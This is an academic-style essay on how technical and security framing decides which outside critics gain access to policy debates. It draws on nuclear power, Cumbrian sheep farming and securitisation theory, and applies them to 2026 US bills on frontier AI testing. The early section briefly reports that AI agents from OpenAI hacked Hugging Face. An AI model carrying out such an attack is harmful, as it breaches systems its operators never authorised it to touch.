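# How technical and security framing affects outside critics' access to policy debates, with application to AI safety

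## What access, influence and framing mean

In the study of politics, a frame is a way of presenting an issue that defines what the problem is and who is competent to solve it. Officials can present the same proposal as a technical problem for specialists, a danger to the country or an ordinary dispute over who gains and who loses, and each frame suggests different people to consult. Sociologists and political scientists have studied how framing affects groups outside government in fields such as medicine, nuclear weapons and encryption. Artificial intelligence is a newer case. It is also an awkward one, because many of the people who campaign about its dangers are themselves technical experts, and the way they frame the problem can exclude others.

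Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind keep releasing stronger models, so a law on frontier AI covers different systems from one year to the next. AI safety is the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm through accidents, misuse or loss of human control. It includes laboratory research on how models behave and campaigns for new laws, and the people involved disagree considerably about how large the danger is.

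### One question, put three ways

During 2026, American politicians argued about whether developers should be required to have new AI models tested before release. The debate became more urgent that summer, after AI agents from OpenAI hacked the technology company Hugging Face. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) described several of the competing bills, which differ as much in who would decide whether testing is required as in how strict they are.

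When testing AI is framed as an engineering problem, the people who count as competent are those who can measure a model. One example is the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican with a graduate degree in AI, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. As Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, companies that train frontier models would have to publish information about them, plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to review by independent verification organisations, which a new under secretary of commerce would license. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed this approach to oversight, argued in a press release that because AI is "hard to measure" and outpaces any law, the government should license competing verifiers and revoke the licence of any whose work does not hold up. A critic with a better test could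 contribute to such a system, but it is less clear what a critic with a different objection would bring.

The same question looks different when it is treated as a matter of national security. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directs agencies to build a classified process for assessing the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, determines which models count as "covered". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other trusted partners. The arrangement is voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, introduced the American AI Security Act in November, which would require developers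 to submit covered models to the NSA before release. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, he argued that outside testing organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace government review. The FRONTIER Act treats independent testers as the competent party, whereas Gottheimer's argument gives them a supporting role, partly because they lack clearances. The security framing does not settle how strict the rule should be, since Trump and Gottheimer both use it but disagree about whether review should be mandatory.

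A third group of politicians starts from rights and livelihoods. A bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, the *Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025*, covers algorithms used in consequential decisions about jobs, housing, credit, health care or policing, so it would cover a frontier model only when someone uses the model for such a decision. The developer must first judge whether harm is plausible, and "harm" includes a more than trivial adverse effect on people because of a protected characteristic such as race or disability. If harm is plausible, the developer must hire an independent auditor, whose evaluation has to describe any consultation with affected communities. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *AI Civil Rights Act* page, written to win support for the bill, lists as a myth the idea that the subject is "only for tech experts" and responds, "This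 is a civil rights issue." On that view, people such as a rejected mortgage applicant and her lawyer have relevant knowledge that the tester lacks.

These presentations overlap in practice. The FRONTIER Act would also let the commerce secretary suspend development in the face of an "imminent catastrophic risk", which is security language. The civil rights bill requires an evaluation detailed enough for a person "having ordinary skill in the art" to understand the algorithm, so even this evaluation is meant for a technical reader. It is safer to classify a frame by who counts as competent under it than by its vocabulary.

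### Frames, venues and outsiders

A technical frame presents an issue as one that specialist knowledge can settle. A security frame presents it as a threat that calls for protection by the state or another authority. Either frame can steer an issue towards a particular venue, an institution with authority over it such as a ministry, court, legislature or treaty conference. In Congress, for example, Obernolte and Trahan began with a single 269-page draft, the Great American AI Act, which Saxena noted might have gone to as many as eight House committees. They split it into separate bills, each of which went to the committee with jurisdiction over its subject. The FRONTIER Act went to Energy and Commerce, which writes consumer protection law, while House leaders sent Gottheimer's bill to both that committee and Intelligence.

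A frame can also change while the venue stays the same. According to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*, the commerce secretary renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. The new name alone does not show that anyone gained or lost access.

An outside critic is a person or organisation that challenges a policy without having a place in the body that decides it. Whether someone is an outsider therefore depends on which body is deciding. A civil society organisation is a non-governmental, non-commercial group such as a charity, union, rights group or campaign. People often confuse the two. Fathom is a nonprofit, but it thanked the FRONTIER Act's sponsors for taking up improvements "from across the field" and promised to keep refining the bill with them, so it is a poor example of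 an outsider to that bill. A researcher at a leading AI laboratory works for a rich company whose chief executive may listen to her, but she can still be an outsider to a defence ministry. Under the June order, agencies share their classified assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate", so she could help to build a model and never learn how the government scored it.

### Being heard and being heeded

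Being heard, having access, having influence and getting a preferred outcome are easy to confuse. A critic is heard when decision-makers notice what she says, which can happen through a newspaper or a march. She has access when a gatekeeper, such as a civil servant or committee chair, lets her take part in a process where officials prepare or make the decision, whether by answering a written consultation or by helping to draft the text. She has influence when the decision changes in a way it would not have without her. She gets her preferred outcome when the decision matches her wishes, whether or not she caused it.

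Events in September 2026 showed how much access and influence can differ. A researcher resigned from Anthropic and wrote in a public thread that AI could "kill us all in a decade". The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, who all have easy access to politicians, called for slower AI development. Both warnings were widely reported. WLRN reported that Trump dismissed the executives' calls and described the claim that AI would destroy the world as a "hoax".

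The standard tool for grading access is still Sherry Arnstein's *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), which she published after advising the US housing department on citizen participation. Its eight rungs are drawn from federal programmes for poor neighbourhoods. The bottom two are manipulation and therapy, where officials set out to "educate" or "cure" the participants. At the next two, informing and consultation, citizens receive information and give their views, but officials are not obliged to heed them. Placation gives citizens seats from which to advise, while officials keep the right to decide. Real power begins at the sixth rung, partnership, where the two sides negotiate. Delegated power gives citizens the majority of the seats or a veto, and citizen control puts them in charge of the programme.

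Arnstein had reason to distrust the word "access". The housing department required cities only to give residents "clear and direct access to the decision-making process", and many mayors correctly read this as permission to keep them in an advisory role. In one of her cases, an official used a technical frame with critics who already had access. Elected residents of a neighbourhood in Providence, Rhode Island, that was half black and half white were discussing where to put six small playgrounds. Several black representatives pointed out that the plan gave four to the white district and two to theirs. A city official answered with a long, highly technical account of costs per square foot and available land. Most of the residents did not follow it, and they endorsed the plan even though federal observers could see that fairer options existed. Arnstein blamed the jargon, but she also blamed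 the official's prestige and the residents' sense that objecting was futile, and we cannot separate the effects of these from a single meeting.

In Philadelphia, by contrast, residents threatened to mobilise a protest against the city's grant application, rewrote its section on participation and won five of eleven seats on the policy committee. They also won a contract worth more than $20,000 a month, from which they paid their own planners and technicians. Only about fifteen of the first 75 cities in the programme achieved any significant power-sharing, and in all but one of those, angry demands from citizens brought it about.

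Arnstein herself acknowledged that neither citizens nor officials are a single bloc, and that a realistic ladder might need 150 rungs. The ladder also measures people's power within a procedure, not what they get out of it. The consultation in the AI Civil Rights Act would sit on the fourth rung at best. But the bill would also let individuals sue, and a lawsuit can force a company to act even if no one has gained more power within a procedure.

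### Measuring influence

Influence is harder to observe than access because measuring it requires comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Dür (2008), in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, adopts a definition of influence as a causal relation between an actor's preferences about an outcome and the outcome itself. Groups can influence outcomes by lobbying officials directly, by swaying public opinion, by helping to choose who holds office, or through structural power, as when a government anticipates that a firm will take its investment elsewhere. Only direct lobbying clearly needs access, so Dür's list suggests that influence does not always require it, although many political scientists treat access as a precondition.

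The simplest measure of influence is reputation, which researchers assess by asking groups, their rivals or expert observers who is influential. This is cheap and may capture every channel of influence at once, but it measures perception, and respondents have their own motives for answering as they do. On European trade policy, non-governmental organisations and business lobbyists each complained that the other side had the influence.

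Process tracing means reconstructing the steps from a group's demand to the decision, usually through documents and interviews. When done well, it lets a researcher test other explanations of the same decision. But if the lobbying took place in private, missing evidence can look like an absence of influence. I expect this problem to be worst for classified decisions.

 Interviewees also misremember, or have reasons to play a group's role up or down.

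The remaining method compares outcomes with preferences. In one version that Dür describes, the researcher measures how far the government's starting position was from a group's ideal, then subtracts how far the final decision was from that ideal. For example, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the Washington lobbying firm BGR, the May draft of the June executive order allowed the government 90 days with a model before release, some industry officials wanted 14, and the signed order gave 30. The gap shrank from 76 days to 16, so industry's apparent influence by this measure was 60 days.

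That number shows the method's weaknesses as well as its appeal. Fourteen days may have been a bargaining position. Trump had pulled the earlier version amid concerns that it could hinder American competitiveness (Morrison Foerster, *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, 2026), and he may have shortened the period for that reason, regardless of what the companies said. The review period is also only one of many features, and Lennett called the two drafts nearly identical (*Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, 2026).

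Two further distortions especially affect outside critics. A group that prevents a worse outcome can look like a failure because policy did not move towards its position. Methods that measure influence by how close the final decision is to a group's demands also understate the influence of groups with extreme demands. Campaigners who ask for a permanent ban on superintelligence and get a reporting rule will score badly even if the rule would not exist without them. Dür recommends combining methods, since process tracing tends to underestimate influence and comparing outcomes with groups' preferences tends to overestimate it.

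### Does the frame do the excluding?

It is hard to establish that a technical or security frame kept critics out of a policy debate, even though it is easy to find policies with such a frame and few critics involved. At least four other factors might have kept the critics out, with the frame merely accompanying those factors.

Money could explain why some groups gain access and others don't. Fraussen and Beyers, in *Who's in and who's out?*, note that policy insiders are a small subset of all interest groups in most political systems, and they examine resources as one possible reason in Belgium. Philadelphia's residents could answer the city's planners partly because they could pay planners of their own. But in a large American project covering 98 issues, summarised by Dür, a group's financial resources only weakly predicted its success, and business did only slightly better than others.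 Money may therefore improve a group's access more reliably than its chances of success.

Party control is another possible explanation. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was then reworking the FRONTIER Act to widen incident reporting and leave more room for stricter state laws, and that she might go ahead without her Republican co-author. If the new version gives critics of the July text more of what they want, the election explains this better than any change of frame, because the bill still relies on audits and disclosure.

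Institutions can also be closed to critics for their own reasons. Lau and colleagues mention reports that some incoming committee leaders lobbied against a special House panel on AI to protect their jurisdictions, which they might have done however AI was described. Public attention matters too, since officials can ignore critics more easily when few voters are following the issue. By late 2026, more voters were following it. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress.

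Some of these explanations can work together with framing rather than compete with it. If officials call a model a security threat and therefore hand it to the NSA, which then admits only people with clearances, the frame has excluded critics by moving the issue to a closed institution. If the NSA already had the issue and the security language followed, the frame did little. The order of events matters a great deal because the theories of securitisation (how an issue comes to be accepted as a threat that justifies exceptional measures) and policy monopoly (control of an issue by a few institutions with a widely accepted image of it) both link frames to institutions. The strongest evidence would come from cases where the frame changed while money, party control, institutions and public attention stayed roughly the same, but such cases are rare.

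## Theories of how technical framing narrows participation

The idea that people in a dispute have reasons to keep others out is older than the study of technical issues. In *Intensity, Visibility, Direction and Scope*, an address to American political scientists, Schattschneider (1957) argued that the outcome of a conflict depends on who takes part. If Harry joins a fight between Tom and Dick, he changes it whatever he does. The winning side therefore wants to keep the conflict small, while the losing side has a reason to look for allies among the bystanders. Schattschneider made this claim central to his book *The Semi-Sovereign People* (1960) and called the two strategies the "privatization" and "socialization" of conflict.

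His address listed ideas that help keep conflicts private, such as free enterprise, localism and privacy, and ideas that help widen them, such as equality and justice. Expertise is on neither list, but calling an issue technical can work much like calling it private, because it gives bystanders a reason to think the dispute is none of their business.

Schattschneider presented his account as a way of looking at politics and said that such a view could not be proved. Widening a conflict is risky for the losing side, since newcomers may join its opponent or bring a bigger quarrel of their own. Schattschneider thought the greatest danger to any cause was a larger, irrelevant conflict that took the public's attention away from it.

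### Images and venues

In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones turned Schattschneider's idea into a theory they could check against records. Their central concept is the policy monopoly, in which the institutions that control an issue and the accepted image of that issue support each other. The book's proposal, *The Politics of Disequilibrium* (1991), covers eight American issues over the twentieth century, including nuclear power, pesticides and tobacco. For each issue, Baumgartner and Jones tracked press coverage and congressional activity over decades and compared the trends with changes in policy.

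*Punctuated Equilibrium* (Cairney 2011), a textbook chapter on the theory, explains how a policy monopoly forms. Often, a burst of public enthusiasm for something such as a new technology leads the government to set up or empower an institution to promote it. The public then loses interest because the problem seems solved, and specialists take over the details. They can describe the remaining work as dull, which discourages attention, or as technical, which disqualifies people without the right training. The institution keeps consulting groups that accept its image of the issue, and their advice gives it no reason to change that image.

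Critics can try to change the image from within by persuading the officials in charge. If that fails, they can go "venue shopping", looking for a more sympathetic venue. A court or a different congressional committee will hear from different people, who may describe the problem in ways that give still more institutions a reason to get involved. So a change of image can lead to a change of venue, and vice versa. Baumgartner and Jones use this feedback to explain why policies can stay much the same for decades and then change quickly.

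In this account, the technical frame is only one of the things that sustain a monopoly. Cairney adds that officials divide policies into pieces too small to interest most people, and that groups inside the circle avoid airing their grievances elsewhere in case they lose their place. Circles can also close without anyone intending to exclude outsiders, because senior politicians can attend to very few issues at a time and leave the rest to officials, who depend on specialist organisations for information. An outside critic might find such a circle just as hard to enter as one designed to exclude her.

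### American nuclear power

Baumgartner and Jones's most detailed case is civilian nuclear power. In the mid-1950s Americans heard that atomic electricity would be "too cheap to meter", and supporters promised jobs, cleaner air and less dependence on imported oil. A federal agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, both promoted and regulated the industry. In Congress, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had exclusive jurisdiction over nuclear bills. According to the abstract of a 1982 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the committee worked symbiotically with the commission, and many basic decisions were made in private before the public heard of them.

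From the late 1960s, environmentalists, local residents and some nuclear scientists challenged this arrangement, at first mostly in the public hearings that the AEC held before licensing a reactor. The hearings gave these critics some access, but the technical frame limited what they could argue. *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission* explains that citizen groups feared a catastrophic accident but could not find a respectable technical basis for this fear. They had to argue about lesser problems instead, such as the cancer risk from the small amounts of radioactivity that reactors release in normal operation. There they could cite two recognised experts from the AEC's own Livermore laboratory, John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, and in 1971 the commission made concessions. The Union of Concerned Scientists later found people inside the nuclear programme who shared its concerns about accidents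 as well.

The New Republic's *Somebody Fouled Up* described other critics who expected to lose the licensing hearings for one plant and were gathering grounds for an appeal. *U.S. Agency Under Fire*, a 1971 newspaper report, listed members of Congress, state legislators, conservationists, housewives and anti-war activists among the AEC's critics.

In the records Baumgartner and Jones collected, the image of nuclear power and the venues that dealt with it changed over the same period. As Cairney summarises them, negative articles about nuclear power began to outnumber positive ones by the 1970s. More congressional committees took up the subject, and their focus became more negative. The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 gave critics grounds to sue, and judges applied it to licensing decisions the AEC had already made. State and local governments used planning laws to delay plants.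 Congress broke up the AEC in 1974, and the Joint Committee ended in 1977. The monopoly was therefore already gone when the 1979 Three Mile Island accident fixed the negative image in the public's mind.

An increase in critical congressional hearings does not by itself show that legislators have changed their minds. Talbert, Jones and Baumgartner, in *Nonlegislative Hearings and Policy Change in Congress*, point out that strict rules decide which committee gets a bill, while committees have much more freedom to hold hearings when there is no bill. They argue that ambitious chairs use such hearings to claim new issues for their committees. A critic may therefore get to testify because a chair wants to expand the committee's jurisdiction. The critic still gains access, which supports the theory's claim that competition between venues helps outsiders. In *Nuclear Power Decision Makers Speak*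 (1983), Lichter wrote that hearings on nuclear power had multiplied and become more hostile, but he cautioned against concluding from this that decision-makers were now as wary of nuclear power as the public was.

Technical framing may explain only part of this. Secrecy also protected the monopoly, because nuclear power grew out of a weapons programme and the Joint Committee had exclusive access to much of the information. The case therefore mixes technical and security framing, a combination that security scholars call technification. The environmental act also opened the courts to critics of all kinds of federal projects, however officials described them. Electricity demand grew more slowly after the oil shock of 1973 while reactors became more expensive to build, so utilities might have stopped ordering them even without a hostile public. For that reason, the case is better evidence about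 access than about influence. This fits the theory, since Baumgartner and Jones, in a 1991 article excerpted in *Subsystem collapse*, define the collapse of such an arrangement as a change that lets interests unfriendly to the industry intrude on policy in critical ways.

Their choice of cases could also make monopolies look more fragile than they are, since the 1991 proposal describes the book as being about how powerful economic interests can be defeated. The theory has had a mixed reception outside the United States. *Nuclear Energy* (2006), a working paper on British nuclear power, found some support for the link between image and venue but also weaknesses in the theory. Later work by Jones and Baumgartner on American federal budgets found many tiny annual changes and a few enormous ones. Of about 3,300 observations, 75 were increases of more than 160%, while a normal distribution would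 predict 15 to 20 outliers in total. This supports the idea that policy changes in bursts, but it doesn't show whether outside critics set them off.

In the early twentieth century, Congress treated tobacco largely as a matter for agricultural experts. The surgeon general's report of 1964 established smoking as a cause of ill health, and by the mid-1970s health committees were holding more hearings on tobacco than agriculture committees were. The issue remained technical after agricultural experts lost their monopoly, but medical expertise displaced theirs, and public health groups entered the debate with it. Critics who can find experts in a rival field to support them may have little need to challenge the technical framing.

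### Who counts as an expert

A rival speciality's chance of a hearing depends on whether others recognise it as a speciality. In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science* (1983), the sociologist Thomas Gieryn studied how scientists settle such questions through boundary work, which means drawing a line between science and non-science, or between expert and lay, to claim or deny authority. One of his examples is John Tyndall, a physicist and popular lecturer in Victorian Britain. Tyndall described science as practical and based on observation when he was competing with the church for influence, but stressed that it was theoretical and worth pursuing for its own sake when he was competing with engineers for money and prestige. Neither description was false, but the first excluded religion from science and the second excluded engineering.

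If Gieryn is right, we should expect institutions to define a competent participant differently depending on who challenges them. An agency may insist on scientific training when local residents challenge it, but tell trained scientists that they come from the wrong field or have never run a reactor. A critic who meets the stated standard could then be held to a different one.

The political scientist Peter Haas was more interested in why governments listen to experts. In *Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination* (1992), he defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise and an authoritative claim to policy-relevant knowledge in their field. Its members share values, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for judging evidence and a policy goal. Officials turn to them when they face a complex problem and do not know what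 their own interests are. The experts' influence lasts longer if some of them take jobs in government. In an earlier study of efforts to reduce pollution in the Mediterranean, Haas found that governments adopted stronger measures where ecologists and marine scientists had joined the administration.

On this account, invitations go to people who already agree with one another about how the problem works. People with relevant experience but different standards of evidence are likely to be left out, even if nobody intends to exclude them. Haas's theory also suggests that outsiders will gain access when the expert community is publicly divided, because officials then have less reason to defer to it. Nuclear power fits this fairly well. Cairney notes that the challenge to the monopoly began with growing dissent among its own experts, which excluded groups then used. The theory is weaker at explaining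 how officials select experts. Officials may adopt a policy because a group of experts agrees on it, or they may consult experts who agree with the policy they already have, and it is hard to tell from outside which has happened.

Gieryn and Haas make different predictions about someone like Gofman, a credentialed insider who turns critic. Haas predicts that his dissent weakens the community's authority and makes it easier for others to join the debate. Gieryn predicts that his colleagues have a motive to argue that he is no longer doing proper science, and that if they succeed, the boundary between experts and outsiders stays in place. Both may happen in the same dispute, so it matters which happens first.

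### The case for leaving decisions to experts

Technical framing can be a tactic, but it also rests on an argument that many people sincerely believe. The argument is that a question such as whether a reactor is safe is factual, that only specialists can judge facts of this kind, and that specialists should therefore make the decision.

Most policy questions have factual parts, such as how often a valve fails or how often an AI model completes a cyberattack in a test. Facts alone can't settle how often is too often, because that depends on what the technology is worth to people and who bears the risk. The Providence official whom Arnstein described gave residents facts about land and costs when they had asked about a fair division of playgrounds. Even questions that look purely factual may have no available scientific answer. In *Science and Trans-Science* (1972), Alvin Weinberg, a nuclear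 physicist who directed the Oak Ridge laboratory, calculated that researchers would need about eight billion mice to find out by direct experiment whether a very low dose of radiation raises the mutation rate in mice by half a per cent. Someone still has to set a limit for such doses and decide whether to err towards caution.

The experience of sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England, is relevant to the second premise, that only specialists can judge the facts. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, rain deposited radioactive caesium on the Cumbrian hills. In June the British government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the affected areas and said the restrictions would last about three weeks. In July it extended them indefinitely, and on some farms they lasted until 2012. The sociologist Brian Wynne interviewed farmers in the area and published his findings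 in *Misunderstood Misunderstanding* (1992).

The scientists' forecast relied on research on clay soils, which bind caesium so that plants can't take it up. The Cumbrian hills have acidic, peaty soils, where caesium stays mobile and passes back into the grass and then into the sheep. The farmers had no way of knowing this, and scientists eventually worked it out. But the farmers knew other things that were relevant to what to do next. One adviser suggested feeding the sheep straw, which farmers said hill sheep would not eat. Scientists also fenced sheep into plots to compare whether spreading a clay mineral on the ground reduced contamination. The farmers warned that sheep used to roaming open hillsides would lose condition in pens and spoil the experiment. The scientists later abandoned the experiment for much the same reasons, without crediting the farmers.

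The farmers also suspected that some of the contamination came from the nearby Sellafield nuclear site, where a reactor had caught fire in 1957. Officials at first attributed the contamination to Chernobyl, but later measurements traced only about half the caesium to Chernobyl. The rest came from older sources, including the 1957 fire and weapons tests.

Wynne's study is good evidence that people without scientific credentials can have knowledge that experts need, and that experts can fail to notice it. It does not show that farmers would have made better decisions about food safety, because they could be right about the straw without being right about the soil. It is also a single case, based on interviews, and the relevant knowledge came from a lifetime of practical work. Other outsiders have had to learn a field from scratch, as AIDS activists in the United States did in the late 1980s.

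The conclusion that specialists should decide doesn't follow even if both premises are true. An engineer may know better than anyone else how likely a reactor is to fail, but this does not give her the right to choose the risk that a town must live with. The philosopher David Estlund argues in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that being correct does not make someone the boss. The conclusion requires a further premise about authority, such as that people have agreed to let specialists decide, or that specialists decide so much better that others ought to accept their decisions. Such a premise may be reasonable when the question is how thick a pipe should be, but it is harder to defend when the question is whether to build the plant.

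A more modest version of the argument survives these objections. In this version, specialists should judge the factual parts of a question, and citizens or their representatives should decide what to do about them. A technical frame would still keep people out, but only from the part of the work they aren't competent to do.

### How far technical participation should extend

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans defended a position of this kind in *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002). They accepted that earlier scholars, including Wynne, had shown that people without credentials can have expertise. But they thought this work had created a new problem, which they called the problem of extension: how to decide who may take part in technical judgements if a degree no longer sets the limit. Without an answer, it is hard to explain why anyone's opinion on a technical matter should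 count for less than anyone else's.

Collins and Evans argued that people should join a technical discussion as experts if they are competent, with or without a credential. They distinguished contributory expertise, which is enough knowledge to contribute to a field, from interactional expertise, which is enough to talk seriously with those who contribute. The Cumbrian farmers had contributory expertise about hill sheep and so belonged in the discussion as experts, which is why Collins and Evans disliked the term "lay expertise". A shopkeeper in the nearest town had no claim to join as an expert, but she had the same political rights as everyone else, including the scientists, and could use them to argue about how much risk was acceptable or who should receive compensation.

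This is a serious defence of limits on participation, and it favours established institutions less than it may seem to. It would have admitted the farmers and excluded some of the credentialed scientists, whose training had taught them little about hill farming. It also gives a reason to resist confident outsiders who are wrong. In the British dispute over the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, parents knew a great deal about their own children, but only studies of large populations could show whether the vaccine caused autism, and those studies found no link.

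The test is hard to apply because someone has to decide who is competent, and the people best placed to do so are usually the recognised experts, who may have an interest in the answer. Gieryn's work suggests that they will sometimes define competence to suit themselves. The farmers' competence is obvious in hindsight because the experiment failed, but in the summer of 1986 the officials either could not see it or did not look for it.

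In 2003, Wynne and the legal scholar Sheila Jasanoff published replies challenging a more basic assumption of Collins and Evans, that an issue arrives with its technical question already defined and the only problem is who should answer it. In *Seasick on the Third Wave?*, Wynne argued that defining the question is itself a matter of public meaning and values, and that experts often do it without noticing. Officials in Cumbria treated the issue as how quickly the caesium would decline, while the farmers also wanted to know whether their farms would survive and whether they could believe institutions that had, in their view, misled them about Sellafield before. Jasanoff, in *Breaking the Waves in Science Studies*, added that expertise gets its authority from particular institutions and political cultures, so we can't treat it simply as a skill that some people have. For her, public participation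 is partly a way to hold experts to account and test their assumptions, which people can do without being experts themselves.

Collins and Evans can accept part of this. Their scheme already has a political part in which everyone has an equal claim, and choosing the question could belong there. They and their critics disagree about whether the political part can be finished before the technical part begins. Often it can't, because analysts make choices throughout their work about which harms to measure, how long to follow them and what to assume where data are missing, and each choice may favour some people over others. But the replies are less helpful on what to do once a question is reasonably clear. If the government needs to know whether a given soil binds caesium, opening the laboratory to more people will help only if they know something about soil.

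Outside critics without technical competence have their strongest claim to participate when the question is being chosen, but agencies often invite the public later, to comment on an answer. Residents at the AEC's hearings could challenge a reactor's emissions, sometimes with help from experts, but the AEC did not use the hearings to ask them whether the country should have a nuclear industry.

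## Theories of how security framing narrows participation

Critics of American nuclear power faced both technical complexity and secrecy, which call for different remedies. Residents who do not understand a reactor can hire an engineer, but an engineer is less help if the relevant file is classified. Many scholars trying to explain what happens when officials treat an issue as a matter of security start from the work of the Copenhagen School, a group that includes Ole Wæver and Barry Buzan.

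### The Copenhagen School's model

Security researchers used to ask mainly which dangers to a state were real and how to counter them. In *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995), Wæver argued that calling something a security problem is what the philosopher J. L. Austin termed a speech act, an utterance that changes something when the right person makes it in the right setting, as saying "I promise" creates an obligation. A state official who invokes security, Wæver argued, claims a special right to use whatever means will stop the danger.

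Buzan, Wæver and Jaap de Wilde developed this into a fuller model in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). In their model, an actor, usually a political leader, makes a "securitising move" by announcing that something valued (the "referent object"), such as the state or the nation, faces a threat to its survival. If an audience accepts the claim, the actor can take exceptional measures, which break rules that people would otherwise expect a government to obey. E-IR's introduction, *Securitisation Theory*, adds that the actor often exaggerates the urgency of the threat, warns of a point of no return and offers a way out.

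*Securitization and the Construction of Security* (McDonald, 2008) includes an example that seems to fit securitization theory well. In August 2001 a cargo ship, the Tampa, rescued more than 400 asylum seekers who were trying to reach Australia. Senior members of the Australian government described asylum seekers as an immediate security threat. The government sent the military to blockade the ship and rejected parts of international refugee law, apparently with the public's consent.

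The 1998 book also places public issues on a spectrum, from issues the state does not deal with, through political issues that people debate in the usual way, to security issues, which governments handle faster and sometimes outside the normal rules. Lene Hansen and Helen Nissenbaum (2009), in *Digital Disaster, Cyber Security, and the Copenhagen School*, point out that the first category is almost empty, because the state regulates nearly everything in some way. They redefine it as the issues that officials settle by consensus and technical measures, without attention from politicians or the media. On this version of the spectrum, outside critics have the best access to issues in the middle, and an issue can leave the middle by becoming either too dull to debate or too dangerous.

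The model also applies to real threats. If an army is on the border, researchers using the model would still ask who has the authority to call it a threat and what people then allow the government to do.

### How critics lose access

The model is mainly about breaking rules and less about who gets to attend a meeting, but its logic suggests at least four ways outside critics could lose access.

The first is secrecy. A threat often involves an enemy who can read whatever the government publishes. Officials can therefore withhold evidence by arguing that its release would help the enemy, and critics have to argue about a danger whose size they cannot check.

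Urgency leaves less time for argument. A written consultation can take months, and critics who ask for one in an emergency may seem to be delaying the response. The time available depends on the kind of danger. Hansen and Nissenbaum note that in cyber disaster scenarios, damage spreads almost instantly, whereas environmental damage usually builds up gradually, which leaves more room for political intervention.

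The issue may also move to a restricted forum. Armies and intelligence services are the obvious bodies to carry out exceptional measures, and they can exclude outsiders by law. Baumgartner and Jones would call this a change of venue, but it is unusually hard for critics to reverse, because the new institution controls the information they need to persuade another institution to take up the issue. Gottheimer relies on this kind of barrier when he argues that outside testers cannot replace government review of AI models because they lack the clearances.

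Finally, critics can come under suspicion of disloyalty. The Copenhagen School's view of security draws a good deal on the political theorist Carl Schmitt, for whom politics rests on the distinction between friends and enemies. If a danger is treated as an enemy, people who doubt the danger can look like the enemy's friends. A milder and probably more common charge is complacency. In a 1991 report on computer security, which Hansen and Nissenbaum quote, an American expert board complained that most people had trouble relating to "the intricacies of malicious computer actions".

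These effects can occur separately. An imminent volcanic eruption creates urgency but gives officials little reason for secrecy, because there is no adversary to hide information from. A long rivalry between two states can produce decades of secrecy with few real deadlines. In AI policy, the theory predicts more secrecy and suspicion when officials are worried about a rival country's systems than when they are worried about an accident with their own. Case histories would be needed to test this prediction.

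### Threats and risks

Officials often talk about risks instead of threats, which can matter considerably to critics. *Securitisation and 'riskification'* (Corry, 2012) distinguishes threats, which directly cause harm, from risks, which concern the conditions that make harm possible. For a coastal town, an approaching storm is a threat that calls for defence, while houses on low ground are part of a risk that calls for long-term precautions such as building rules. Corry calls presenting an issue as a risk "riskification" and treats it as a separate process from securitisation, with its own advantages and dangers.

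Riskification is easier to combine with ordinary regulation. Building rules don't need to be kept secret from an enemy, and a regulator who expects to enforce them for decades can usually spend a few months consulting people first. Safety margins and thresholds also give critics something definite to dispute. But someone has to calculate the risk, which can bring back the technical frame and its barriers. Risk also never falls quite to zero, so managing it has no natural end. Corry describes other writers' worry that the language of risk makes exceptional measures permanent and extends them to hypothetical dangers.

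Research on climate change adaptation shows how the languages of risk and security can coexist. A Stockholm University project contrasts risk governance, which accommodates everyday risks, with securitisation, which calls for extraordinary measures and particular actors. Rhinard, Morsut and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding variation in national climate change adaptation*, ask whether national policies show signs of securitisation and, if so, which type. *Dutch national climate change adaptation policy through a securitization lens* found signs of riskification in water policy but not in policy on heat or drought. Dutch policy also concentrated on buildings and neglected health care, social care and the capabilities of the citizens most at risk. This suggests that calm, long-term policy can still overlook the people in most danger, though the study does not show that risk language caused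 the neglect.

Managing security risks can be less open than publicly declaring a threat. In *Riskification and the production of threat*, Aanonsen and Augestad Knudsen compare EINSTEIN, the US government's system for detecting intrusions into its computer networks, with parts of Prevent, a British counter-terrorism programme. They argue that calculating and profiling risk has become the default way to govern security in both fields. Someone whom a programme flags as a risk may never find out, and so may have no chance to respond as they could if a minister publicly denounced them as a threat.

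A law can use the word "risk" and still follow the logic of threat. The FRONTIER Act's clause on "imminent catastrophic risk" creates an emergency power against a threat, while its rules on incident reports and independent verification are much closer to what Corry means by risk.

### Experts on a danger that the public cannot inspect

Technical and security framing can also reinforce each other. Hansen and Nissenbaum call the result technification, in which the public comes to see a security issue as understandable only to technical experts and those experts' advice as politically neutral. Their main example is American cyber security policy from the early 1990s to the late 2000s.

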